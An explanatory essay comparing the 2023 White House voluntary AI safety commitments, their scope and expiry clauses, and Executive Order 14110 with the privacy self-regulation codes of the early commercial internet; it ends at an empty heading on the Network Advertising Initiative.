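# The 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments compared with earlier internet industry self-regulation

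## What voluntary commitments are and why companies make them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract requires a company to make or keep. American technology companies have made such promises since the 1990s, usually while the government was considering regulation. Online firms promised to handle personal data fairly, and advertising networks promised to let people opt out of targeted ads. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House on testing, security and disclosure, and nine more companies joined them by July 2024.

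Members of Congress introduced several general privacy bills between 1999 and 2001, while the early internet pledges were in force, and none became law. The pledges may have taken the place of legislation, but the bills might have failed anyway. The same question now applies to AI companies' promises. Answering it requires understanding why companies make such promises and what happens to companies that break them.

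### From a promise to a law

Self-regulation goes further than a single promise, because an industry writes rules for itself and usually polices them too. In privacy, according to Ira Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* (2011), a trade association or a group of firms usually sets rules for the use of personal information, along with procedures for applying them to its members. The written rules are called a code of conduct. *Self-Regulation Model, The*, an entry by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, divides self-regulation into three jobs: writing the rules, starting enforcement and judging breaches. Industry can do one of these jobs and leave the others to the state. For instance, a company may write its own privacy policy and a government agency may enforce it.

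Rubinstein therefore treats self-regulation as a range on a scale rather than the opposite of law. He takes the scale from Joseph Rees, a scholar of workplace safety regulation, and divides its middle according to how strictly the government approves and monitors the industry's actions.

| Position on the scale | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | Industry | Industry | Privacy seals that websites display |
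| Weakly mandated | Industry, with informal approval from an agency | Industry; the agency acts if someone brings it a violation | Network Advertising Initiative |
| Strongly mandated | Industry, above a minimum set by law | Industry, under close agency supervision | Children's privacy safe harbor |
| Direct regulation | Government | Government | Fair Credit Reporting Act |

The strongly mandated row contains the statutory safe harbor, an industry code that a regulator approves under a law, so that following the code counts as obeying the law. The standard American example comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires children's websites to obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. An industry body can submit its own guidelines to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer protection law.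 According to Rubinstein's *Guest Blog on Privacy Safe Harbors*, the guidelines must meet or exceed the statute's requirements, include mandatory, independent checks on members, and give members a real incentive to comply, such as public reporting of disciplinary action or referral of violators to the FTC.

One of these programmes, run by an industry body called the Children's Advertising Review Unit, left a record good enough to judge. It reported on almost 200 cases between 2000 and 2008, most of which began with its own routine monitoring of websites. According to Rubinstein, the company agreed to change its practices in every case, and one referral to the FTC ended in a $400,000 settlement. The FTC had brought only fifteen cases of its own under the act since 2000. Yet fewer than 100 firms had joined any of the four approved programmes. The statute binds a firm whether it joins or not,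 so membership adds costs and removes few duties. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy advocacy group, discusses these programmes alongside purely industry-run ones but stresses that they differ significantly, because their members must follow a statute's substantive standards.

Another safe harbor scheme, the US–EU Safe Harbor Agreement, had no such statute behind it. Under the agreement, in force from 2000, American firms certified to the Department of Commerce that they would follow privacy principles the two governments had negotiated, and could then receive personal data from Europe. About 2,000 firms were on the department's list when Rubinstein wrote. A 2004 report for the European Commission found frequent and sometimes flagrant violations, and no sign that anyone had received or handled a complaint. In 2008 the consulting firm Galexia found that many firms claimed to belong although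 they had dropped off the official list. The FTC announced its first enforcement action in the summer of 2009. Rubinstein concludes that the agreement was strongly mandated in theory and close to purely voluntary in practice. Both outside studies relied heavily on what firms published, so they cannot show how firms handled data internally, but they can show whether firms met the easiest requirement, which was to post the promised policy.

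### The threat of regulation

One reason a firm might accept limits that no law imposes is to head off a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this idea. People who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, and they will do so only if the law would bring them more than the campaign costs. Firms can dissuade them by granting part of what they want in advance. The firm thus deters its opponents by making them better off, whereas in the usual economic models of deterrence an established company keeps a newcomer out by worsening the newcomer's prospects.

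Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, so its expected cost is 0.4 × 100 = 40. A pledge costs 10 and cuts the chance of the law to 10%. The firm's total expected cost with the pledge is 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20, so it pledges. Then an election lowers the chance of a law to 5%, even without a pledge. Doing nothing now has an expected cost of 5, which is less than the cost of the pledge alone, so the firm drops the pledge.

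More generally, write *L* for the cost of the law, *c* for the cost of the pledge, and *p₀* and *p₁* for the chance of the law without and with the pledge. Pledging pays when

*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L*.

With the numbers above, the pledge is worth making only if it lowers the chance of a law by more than ten percentage points, which is impossible when that chance is only 5%. When *c* is close to zero, as it is when a firm promises to do what it already does, the pledge is worth making under almost any threat of regulation, however faint. An observer therefore learns very little from a company's signature without knowing what the pledge cost the company.

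The people who want the law also have to weigh its benefits against the cost of campaigning for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the law is worth 50 to them and a successful campaign costs 30, for a net gain of 20. If the pledge already gives them 25, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the campaign would cost. They therefore don't campaign, and they end up with 25 instead of 20. The 1999 working paper of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* states more generally that, under certain conditions, self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off once the costs of influencing policy are counted. This is a serious argument for pledges, but it depends on the firm keeping its promise. If the firm keeps only half of it, or abandons it after the campaigners have disbanded, they have less than a campaign would have won them and must pay for a new one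 from the beginning.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when this measure rose. The result fits the model, but the proxy is imprecise. Where more people join conservation groups, firms may also expect boycotts, lawsuits or more demanding customers, any of which could produce the same cuts. Innes and Sam (2008) list several such motives for voluntary pollution control, including avoiding liability, attracting fewer inspections, and prompting tighter standards, which a firm wants when they hurt its competitors more than itself.

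The evidence for the internet industry is historical. Rubinstein and Hirsch (2012) told the Department of Commerce in *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct* that firms had been far more willing to adopt a code when they faced a credible threat of stricter regulation.

The threat of a law usually applies to a whole industry, which creates a free-rider problem. If pledges by the invented firm's competitors have already cut the chance of a law from 40% to 12%, and its own signature would cut it by only two more points, signing would bring the firm a benefit of 2 at a cost of 10, so it does better by letting the others sign. Rubinstein, drawing on work by Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, adds the firm that signs but only pretends to comply. Pressure from other members or formal sanctions may deal with such a firm, but the code doesn't apply to a firm that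 never joined, and curbing that firm may require direct government action.

Lyon, one of the model's three inventors, later studied agreements that the government itself sponsors, offering firms modest technical help and good publicity in return for reaching environmental goals. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) presents a model in which such agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a pollution tax infeasible. The pledge is then a result of the tax's failure, not its cause. Outsiders see the same thing in both cases, because officials announce a pledge and no law follows. To tell the cases apart, one has to know how likely the law was before anybody pledged.

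### The case for self-regulation

Some arguments for self-regulation do not depend on avoiding a law, and the most common of these is speed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors self-regulation, argues that command-and-control rules are a poor fit for fast-changing technology, and that self-regulation spares the government from building new enforcement machinery and going through a slow rule-making process. Rubinstein, who does not oppose privacy law, grants that internet firms understand their technology and business models better than FTC staff or privacy advocates do. An industry code can also fit its rules to a particular kind of business, while a statute tends to treat very different firms alike.

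Reputation is another reason companies make commitments. The economists Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard, whose work Rubinstein reviews, argued that an online marketer's main asset is its standing with consumers, and they collected cases in which bad publicity had forced firms to change or cancel plans for using personal data. On this view, the market punishes careless companies before regulators act. But customers can only respond to practices they know about. The legal scholar Jerry Kang had already argued in 1998 that most people don't know how firms process their information, and that consumers are too many and too scattered to bargain for better terms. Another legal scholar, Paul Schwartz, called the result a subsidy to companies that exploit personal data. Rubinstein considers the dispute unresolved. He thinks the market's defenders neglect how weak the consumer's position is, and its critics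 never estimate what strong privacy rules would cost or who would pay.

He also describes an effect that the threat model leaves out. To write a code, people from rival firms have to argue about how their industry ought to behave. Someone inside each company must then persuade its executives to sign, and afterwards has a reason to make sure the company keeps its word. The size of this effect is hard to measure. If there is any, some pledges should outlast the threat that produced them, and the arithmetic above would be too pessimistic.

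Rubinstein's background is relevant to assessing his argument. He spent 17 years in Microsoft's legal department before joining New York University, according to the biography in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers*. He nonetheless concludes that statutory safe harbors work better than any code that industry alone writes or enforces.

### When breaking a voluntary promise is unlawful

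A company does not have to promise anything, but if it makes a public promise, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, may apply to that promise. The FTC's deception authority is its power to act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking their own public promises.

A deception case starts with a representation, which can be an outright statement, an implication, or an omission that leaves a false impression. It can appear in an advertisement, a privacy policy or an announcement that the company follows a certain code. The representation must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. This requirement excludes trivial falsehoods, such as a misstatement about the colour of a firm's server room, but it can cover a promise never to sell medical records,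 which may be the reason a patient signed up. The mismatch between what the company told people and what it did is unlawful even if the company was free to say nothing.

This gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against making promises. As Rubinstein and Hirsch point out, a firm that signs a code can face a deception case for breaking it, a risk it avoids by staying out. The FTC can also pursue unfair practices, which require no promise, and Rubinstein and Hirsch urged it to use that power against firms outside the codes. Stricter enforcement raises *c* in the earlier inequality. The pledges that firms still make become more believable, but fewer firms will make them, and those that do have more reason to word them vaguely, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to delete records after 18 months than a promise to take privacy seriously.

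Enforcement also requires a regulator with enough resources. The World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* argues that companies know the FTC lacks the resources to police a code covering hundreds or thousands of them. It also asks how the agency could act against a programme that its whole industry has abandoned. A company that openly withdraws a promise before changing its conduct is harder to pursue than one that secretly breaks it, because nobody can easily claim that the withdrawn promise still misled them.

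### What to ask of a pledge

Six facts about a pledge bear on whether it could have done the work of a law:

- who wrote it, and whether anyone outside the industry had a hand in it
- how precise it was, since a vague promise is cheap to make and difficult to break
- who checked whether companies kept it, and whether the checker published the results
- what a breach cost, in money, membership or reputation
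- how a company could leave, and whether leaving cost it anything
- what law followed, if any

The last of these needs the most care. A law passed later may copy the pledge or fix its failures. If no law passes, the useful evidence is whether a bill had serious support before the companies signed, and whether the lawmakers who then dropped it cited the pledge as their reason.

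## What the companies promised the White House in 2023

The AI commitments grew out of a meeting on 4 May 2023 between Vice President Kamala Harris and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023), they discussed how open the companies should be about their AI systems, how to test the systems for safety, and how to protect them from attackers. The July commitments cover all three subjects. On 9 June the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said in a podcast interview that officials were already working on commitments with the leading companies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) attributes the voluntary approach partly to concern that regulation would move too slowly for the technology.

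On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments at the White House. In September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple signed in July 2024, while preparing to release its Apple Intelligence features (Tech Brew, *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI*, 2024).

The administration helped write the commitments and seems to have negotiated them with the companies. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* credits the administration with crafting them and with bringing companies together to work them out. The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments, according to its fact sheet, which is reprinted in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy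 documents. Civil rights and union leaders attended listening sessions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, complained in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation.

### Why the companies signed

Microsoft argued that early codes of conduct would make AI safer and help more people benefit from it. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* that governments were considering new laws for highly capable AI, and that the commitments gave them specific practices to discuss. Neither company publicly gave avoiding a law as a reason. Beyond the shared commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to have experts from outside its product teams red-team high-risk systems before deployment, deliberately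 trying to make them fail or do harm. It also promised to advocate a national registry of high-risk AI systems.

These statements don't rule out self-interest. A company that wanted no law would be unlikely to campaign for a registry, but one that expects a law anyway can gain by supplying the first draft. Some parts of the pledge also required fairly little of the companies. The law firm WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* that many AI companies already practised red-teaming. For that promise, *c* in the earlier inequality was low, so signing it revealed little.

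### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full July text. Some of its promises concern things an outsider could look for, such as a published report, while others describe an attitude. Several refer to model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

| Commitment | What someone could check | What the wording leaves open |
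|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with help from independent experts | Whether the company publishes its red-teaming procedures | How much attention to each danger counts as "significant" |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether it has founded or joined a forum for shared standards | How closely it must work with governments |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Whether it restricts staff access and looks for insider threats, though only an inspector inside the company could see this | How secure is "appropriately secure" |
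| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | Whether it runs a bounty programme, contest or prize that covers its AI systems | How large the rewards must be |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Whether it offers watermarks or data about a file's origin, and a tool to detect its own content | What makes a mechanism "robust" |
| 6. Report publicly on what models can and can't do | Whether a report exists and includes the required test results | Which releases are "significant" enough to need one |
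| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | Almost nothing | What counts as "advancing privacy" or "protecting children" |
| 8. Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | Whether it supports any relevant research or education | How much support is enough |

The sixth commitment is the most useful to an outside checker. A model report, which developers also call a system card or model card, must cover the safety evaluations, the significant limitations, the model's effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a report covers all four. But the company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it considers irresponsible to disclose, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

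The first commitment lists dangers that red-teamers should examine, including help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and a model's ability to control physical equipment or copy itself. If a company tests for all of these and finds that its new model gives excellent advice on making a pathogen, it should disclose its testing procedures, but it has not promised to delay the release. Ee and O'Brien pointed out this gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They also noted that the companies did not say how they would decide whether to release a model's weights to the public, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the others.

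The fact sheet that accompanied the text made the promises sound broader than they were. It described security testing of the companies' "AI systems" before release, but the commitment covers only major releases of certain new models. It also said users would know when content was AI-generated, but the detailed promise applies only to audio and visual content, so a company could keep it without marking AI-generated text.

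Four of the companies acted on the second commitment within five days. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to support safety research, identify best practices and share information about risks. "Frontier" refers to AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, though Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defined them more narrowly as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. Members had to develop and deploy such models and show a strong commitment to safety. The founders planned an advisory board, a charter and an executive board, but announced no procedure for inspecting members or expelling any that broke their promises. The forum therefore met the commitment's requirement to establish one, but did not police the industry. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among the founders. *Microsoft, Google,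 and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) described the forum as possibly the first true AI lobby.

### Which models the promises cover

Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July scope clause limits it to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 contain this limit, and they include most of the promises that anyone could check. Those five commitments therefore applied only to future models, and to none that the public could use on the day of the announcement.

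The word "current" may refer to the frontier in July 2023 or to the frontier on the day a company releases a new model. The difference is large for a model that is strong but not the strongest. Suppose there were an agreed scale of general ability, and the best model of July 2023 scored 100 on it. Two years later, company A has a model that scores 150, while company B's best scores 60. B then releases a new model that scores 120, and A releases a cheaper one that scores 130.

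| New model | July wording, frontier fixed at 100 | July wording, frontier on release day (150) | September wording, company's own best on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's model, scoring 120 | Covered | Not covered | Covered, because B's best scored 60 |
| A's cheaper model, scoring 130 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, because A's best scored 150 |

The last column follows the scope clause in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories. The clause compares a new model with the most advanced one produced by "the company making the commitment" instead of the most advanced in the industry. B therefore has to red-team and report on its new model even though A is far ahead. The change made sense for the companies that joined in September, because otherwise a company well behind the leaders could sign and have almost no obligations for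 its models. But the September wording lets A release a cheaper model that the promises don't cover, even if millions of people use it and it is stronger than B's.

The model names in the July clause favour the fixed reading, because a list of 2023 models is an odd way to define a frontier that moves every few months. On that reading, the promises cover more companies as more of them overtake GPT-4, rather than only the current leader, as the other reading implies. Either way, the White House did not specify how to judge whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, so each company could decide for itself.

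The September text is softer in other ways. Companies should consider the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming and information sharing should be consistent with their "contractual obligations". A company could therefore agree with a customer to keep test results confidential, then cite that agreement as a reason not to share them. The White House did not announce that the first seven companies had moved to this version or specify which version Apple signed.

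### How long the promises last

The expiry clause is the same in both versions. Companies intend the commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". "Intend" only describes what the companies planned in 2023, so the clause is not a promise to continue until there is a law. They did not agree to give notice before stopping or to explain why. A company that openly changed its plans could tell the FTC that it had been sincere in 2023.

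The clause does not specify whose regulations would count. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* called the timing of federal rules an open question, but the clause does not mention federal rules. A company might argue that a European or Californian law had released it from the pledge. The replacement also does not have to be as strict as the pledge. If a law required a one-page safety summary for each new model, it would arguably cover the same issue as the sixth commitment, and a company could then replace a detailed report with a single page. The clause also doesn't settle whether a law on watermarks alone would end the fifth commitment, all eight, or none.

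If no such regulation ever arrives, the commitments have no end date. Companies would then be expected to keep them indefinitely, even though they have the least reason to comply when the threat of regulation is weakest.

### A first step without a monitor

In its introduction to the July text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. The introduction was the government's own statement, and OpenAI left it out when it republished the list of promises. The companies did endorse a vaguer sentence describing the commitments as designed to advance a "legal and policy regime" for generative AI. The September text has no such introduction, though the White House's announcement that month called the pledges "an important bridge to government action".

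Until the government took further action, the commitments had no monitor. The companies promised to draw on independent experts, but the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies had to publish reports about their models, but not about whether they were keeping the eight promises.

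The commitments also set no deadline. The companies were to begin immediately, but a company without a watermark a year later could say it was still developing one. The promise to mark content applied only to AI systems introduced after the watermarking system was ready, so a company that took longer to develop one would also have less content to mark. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that officials could not give a timeline for outside checks or for the companies' own progress reports.

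The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. Zients told NPR that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them, and added that legislation was necessary. One such lever was the FTC's authority to act against deceptive practices, but few of the promises were precise enough for the FTC to enforce this way, as the table above shows.

Critics immediately pointed out gaps in the commitments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, wrote in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies to Manage* (2023) that voluntary commitments were not enough for Big Tech and that Congress and regulators had to set enforceable rules. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the mismanagement of social media had shown how much lip service companies offer. Axios listed subjects the pledges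 left out, including privacy rights, the data used to train models, payment for creators and the effect on jobs. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, worried that established companies could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say.

The most important criticism for a comparison with internet self-regulation was that the pledges could delay a law. Axios observed that they fell well short of several bills then before Congress, and that opponents of tougher legislation could use them as a reason to go slowly. A White House official replied that the administration was talking to Congress and that legislation was still needed. Ee and O'Brien left open whether the pledges would lead to regulation or block it. The text of the pledges alone doesn't show which the government intended, but what it did next is some evidence.

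### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, 101 days after the ceremony, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Most of its opening sections gave instructions to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to impose duties on companies within 90 days.

The duties applied to developers of what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Until officials settled on a technical definition, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was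 10²³. Companies would have to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the dangers

Owners also had to report computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold for models in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. The 10²⁶ figure removed a weakness of the scope clause, because a company can count its computing operations without deciding whether its model is "overall more powerful" than a rival's.

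The reporting duty overlapped with commitments 1, 3 and 6 and made part of what they covered mandatory. But companies had to report to the federal government, while the sixth commitment promised reports to the public. Section 4.2 did not require companies to obtain a licence or pass a test before releasing a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any relevant tests they had conducted, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

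The order supports the view that the administration meant the pledges as an interim step toward binding rules. The administration announced in July that it was preparing an order, and introduced mandatory reporting just over three months later. But it did not treat the order as a replacement for the pledges. When Apple joined nine months after the order, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the order as building on the commitments. It also called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", though a year earlier the White House had described them as only a first step.

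An executive order was also a weak basis for permanent rules. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, described as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defense. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, had said in July that going beyond voluntary frameworks would require action by Congress (CNAS 2023). Zients had also said the administration would ask Congress for the authority to make its measures last. Without a statute, the next president could cancel the order alone, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

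## Privacy codes of the early commercial internet, 1997 to 2007

The Clinton administration also preferred company promises to new laws in its 1997 policy on electronic commerce. According to Rubinstein, officials feared that regulation would raise prices, reduce the supply of services and fall behind the technology. They wanted industry to write its own privacy codes and develop tools for people to protect their data. They treated a law as a fallback in case self-regulation failed, whereas Biden's officials intended it as the next step.

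The FTC had held workshops on online privacy since 1995. In 1996, industry representatives argued that a law would stifle a young market, raise costs and so drive advertisers off the internet, and make it harder to learn from the market how much privacy people wanted. Privacy advocates replied that self-regulation would not deter the worst companies unless people had enforceable rights. The agency sided with industry at first. The FTC (1998) told Congress that better privacy would raise consumers' confidence and draw more of them into the online market, which would benefit companies too.

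### Three reports to Congress

To judge whether self-regulation was working, the FTC used principles that governments in the United States, Canada and Europe had developed since 1973, known as fair information practices. For an online bookshop, they would mean:

- notice: the shop tells customers what data it collects and how it uses them
- choice: a customer who gives an address for a delivery can refuse to let the shop use it for marketing
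- access: customers can see the data the shop holds about them and correct mistakes
- security: the shop takes reasonable steps to keep the data accurate and safe from unauthorised use

The FTC added a fifth element, enforcement, because the other four mean little if nobody can penalise a shop that ignores them.

In March 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed more than 1,400 websites. *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998) reported that more than 85% collected personal information. In a sample of 674 sites representing American commercial websites as a whole, only 14% gave any notice of their information practices, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. One medical clinic's website invited people to send their names, insurers and medical problems without telling them how the clinic would use the information. Industry associations' guidelines generally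 encouraged notice and some choice, but Landesberg and colleagues found that the guidelines did not provide for access, security or enforcement.

Children's sites worried the FTC most. Of those it surveyed, 89% collected personal information from children, and only 23% told them to ask a parent first. One site asked children whether their parents owned mutual funds. The FTC asked Congress for a children's privacy law immediately and postponed its recommendation on adults' privacy. Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, warned companies to write new guidelines or risk having Congress do it for them, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. In July the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that industry's efforts were "inadequate and disappointing" and recommended a general privacy law unless companies made significant progress by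 the end of the year.

Companies had already begun to respond. On 22 June, the same month as the FTC's report, a coalition called the Online Privacy Alliance announced privacy guidelines, and the Better Business Bureaus announced a privacy seal for websites. By the following year, many more sites were posting notices. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) relied on two industry-funded surveys by Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University. The FTC ran its own survey again in early 2000.

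| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample: any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Broad sample: notice, choice, access and security, at least in part | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites: notice, choice, access and security, at least in part | – | 22% | 42% |

The rise from 14% to 66% exaggerates the progress. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a business registry that included obscure sites, while Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest servers. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned against comparing the two directly. A fairer comparison is with the busiest sites in 1998, 71% of which had already posted something. The figures for all four practices are also only roughly comparable. Culnan counted any site that posted at least one statement about each practice, while in 2000 the FTC examined what the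 statements promised.

In both years, companies were much more willing to post a notice than to adopt all four practices. A notice takes only a few hours of a lawyer's time, so *c* in the earlier inequality was low. To give customers access to their data, a company needs a way to find each person's records, confirm who is asking and correct any errors.

Even a bare privacy notice had some value, because the FTC could use its deception authority against a company that violated it. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, the FTC accused GeoCities, one of the most popular websites, of misrepresenting why it collected personal information from adults and children. The settlement required GeoCities to post a prominent privacy notice and get parents' consent before collecting data from children. But most sites in the FTC's broad sample that year had posted no notice, so the agency had no promise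 to enforce.

In July 1999 the FTC voted 3 to 1 to tell Congress in a report that a general privacy law was "not appropriate at this time". Landesberg and Mazzarella cited the new guidelines, seals and notices as signs of progress but acknowledged that few sites had adopted all four practices. The codes thus helped delay the agency's request for a law.

The agency changed its mind ten months later. In the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), a 3–2 majority concluded that industry efforts alone "have not been sufficient". Only about 8% of sites in the broad sample displayed a privacy seal. The majority asked Congress to require consumer websites to follow all four practices and to let an agency write detailed rules. Industry programmes would continue under the proposed law. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, objecting that his colleagues had not considered the costs and benefits of regulation.

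### Why Congress passed no general law

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 25 May 2000, three days after the FTC released its report. FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* described most members as interested in some kind of legislation, at least to set standards for notice. The committee did not consider a specific approach that day.

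Companies soon began promoting an alternative. In June, executives from IBM, Ford, AT&T and other firms founded the Privacy Leadership Initiative. In early 2001 it announced a $30–40 million campaign to show people how to protect their own privacy with technology. The group said it aimed to build trust between consumers and businesses. Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon, in their history of these codes for the World Privacy Forum, argue that the group existed to promote self-regulation. They note that it handed its work to other organisations in mid-2002, once the threat of regulation had diminished.

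Congress held hearings on several privacy bills, and one got through committee, but none became law. Rubinstein points to strong opposition from parts of industry and to the number of congressional committees that claimed authority over privacy. *Privacy, Self-Regulation and Statutory Safe Harbors* (Rubinstein, 2009), an early draft of the same study, also summarises a cost argument against a law, which the legal scholar Fred Cate made to Congress in 2001. Cate said that easy access to consumer data made credit cheaper and fraud easier to detect. He added that consumers tend to ignore privacy notices, so requiring companies to ask for consent would waste money.

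Timothy Muris, who became chairman of the FTC in 2001, shared these doubts. In October he announced that the agency would focus on specific harms, such as identity theft, online stalking and spam. He proposed a national list for people who did not want telemarketing calls, and promised to pursue websites that broke their own privacy policies. But he thought a broad privacy law would be "extraordinarily difficult" to write. He cited the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law that required banks to send notices to their customers. "Acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," he said.

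Muris cited the cost and difficulty of a law, not the success of industry codes. But the codes may have mattered in 1999 by helping to delay the FTC's request for a general law. When the request came, only eight months remained before a new president took office. A request a year earlier would have had more time, though the same industry opposition might have defeated it.

Some members of Congress wanted to put industry codes under a law rather than treat self-regulation as a substitute for one. Rubinstein lists bills from 1999 and 2002 that included statutory safe harbors. This interest continued after Muris changed the FTC's course.

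### The Individual Reference Services Group

Data brokers wrote a code for themselves while the FTC was still debating rules for websites. Fourteen companies that sold services for identifying or finding people announced the Individual Reference Services Group at an FTC workshop in June 1997. Members included Acxiom, Lexis-Nexis and the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and Trans Union.

The code limited how members used and distributed non-public information about people's private lives. It also barred them from supplying that information to look-up services that did not follow the code. A service that refused to follow it could therefore lose some of its suppliers. This risk reduced the free-rider problem, at least while the large suppliers belonged to the group.

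Each member of the group had to undergo an annual review and make a summary public. The World Privacy Forum found evidence that at least some members had conducted reviews, but the group did not post the reports on its website. Gellman and Dixon did not check whether members had published them elsewhere. They therefore could not judge how thorough the reviews were, or whether anyone had broken the rules.

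The FTC had called the code's principles "innovative and far-reaching" in a report to Congress and said they should substantially reduce the risk of misuse. It recommended giving the group a chance to show that they worked. But it also identified a potentially significant gap. The code gave people no way to see the public records a broker held about them. If a broker accidentally attached a stranger's bankruptcy to someone's file, that person might never find out. The group agreed to revisit the issue in 18 months and to consider a study of how often such errors occurred.

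The World Privacy Forum's text in one place dates the FTC's report to 1999, but Landesberg and Mazzarella list it under December 1997. The date affects how much weight the FTC's praise deserves, because the agency endorsed the code about six months after the group's announcement, before it could have had much evidence of how companies behaved under the annual reviews.

In September 2001 the group announced it was closing. Its lawyer, Ron Plesser, said it made no sense to continue "when this information is now regulated under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act". Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive. They argue that the act applies to financial institutions such as banks and insurers, not to look-up services, and point out that Congress had passed it almost two years earlier. Citing unnamed reports from the time, they say members no longer wanted to pay for an expensive programme because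 they had stopped fearing regulation.

Plesser's claim was narrower than the one Gellman and Dixon rebut. He said the law regulated the information, not that it regulated every member as a financial institution. The act also limits how other companies may reuse customer data they receive from a bank, so it could restrict some of the brokers' data. But this only partly justifies the closure, because the code had covered non-public personal information from any source, while the act covers financial institutions' customer data.

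The expiry clause in the AI commitments could lead to a similar dispute, although the data brokers made their argument without such a clause.

### The Network Advertising Initiative

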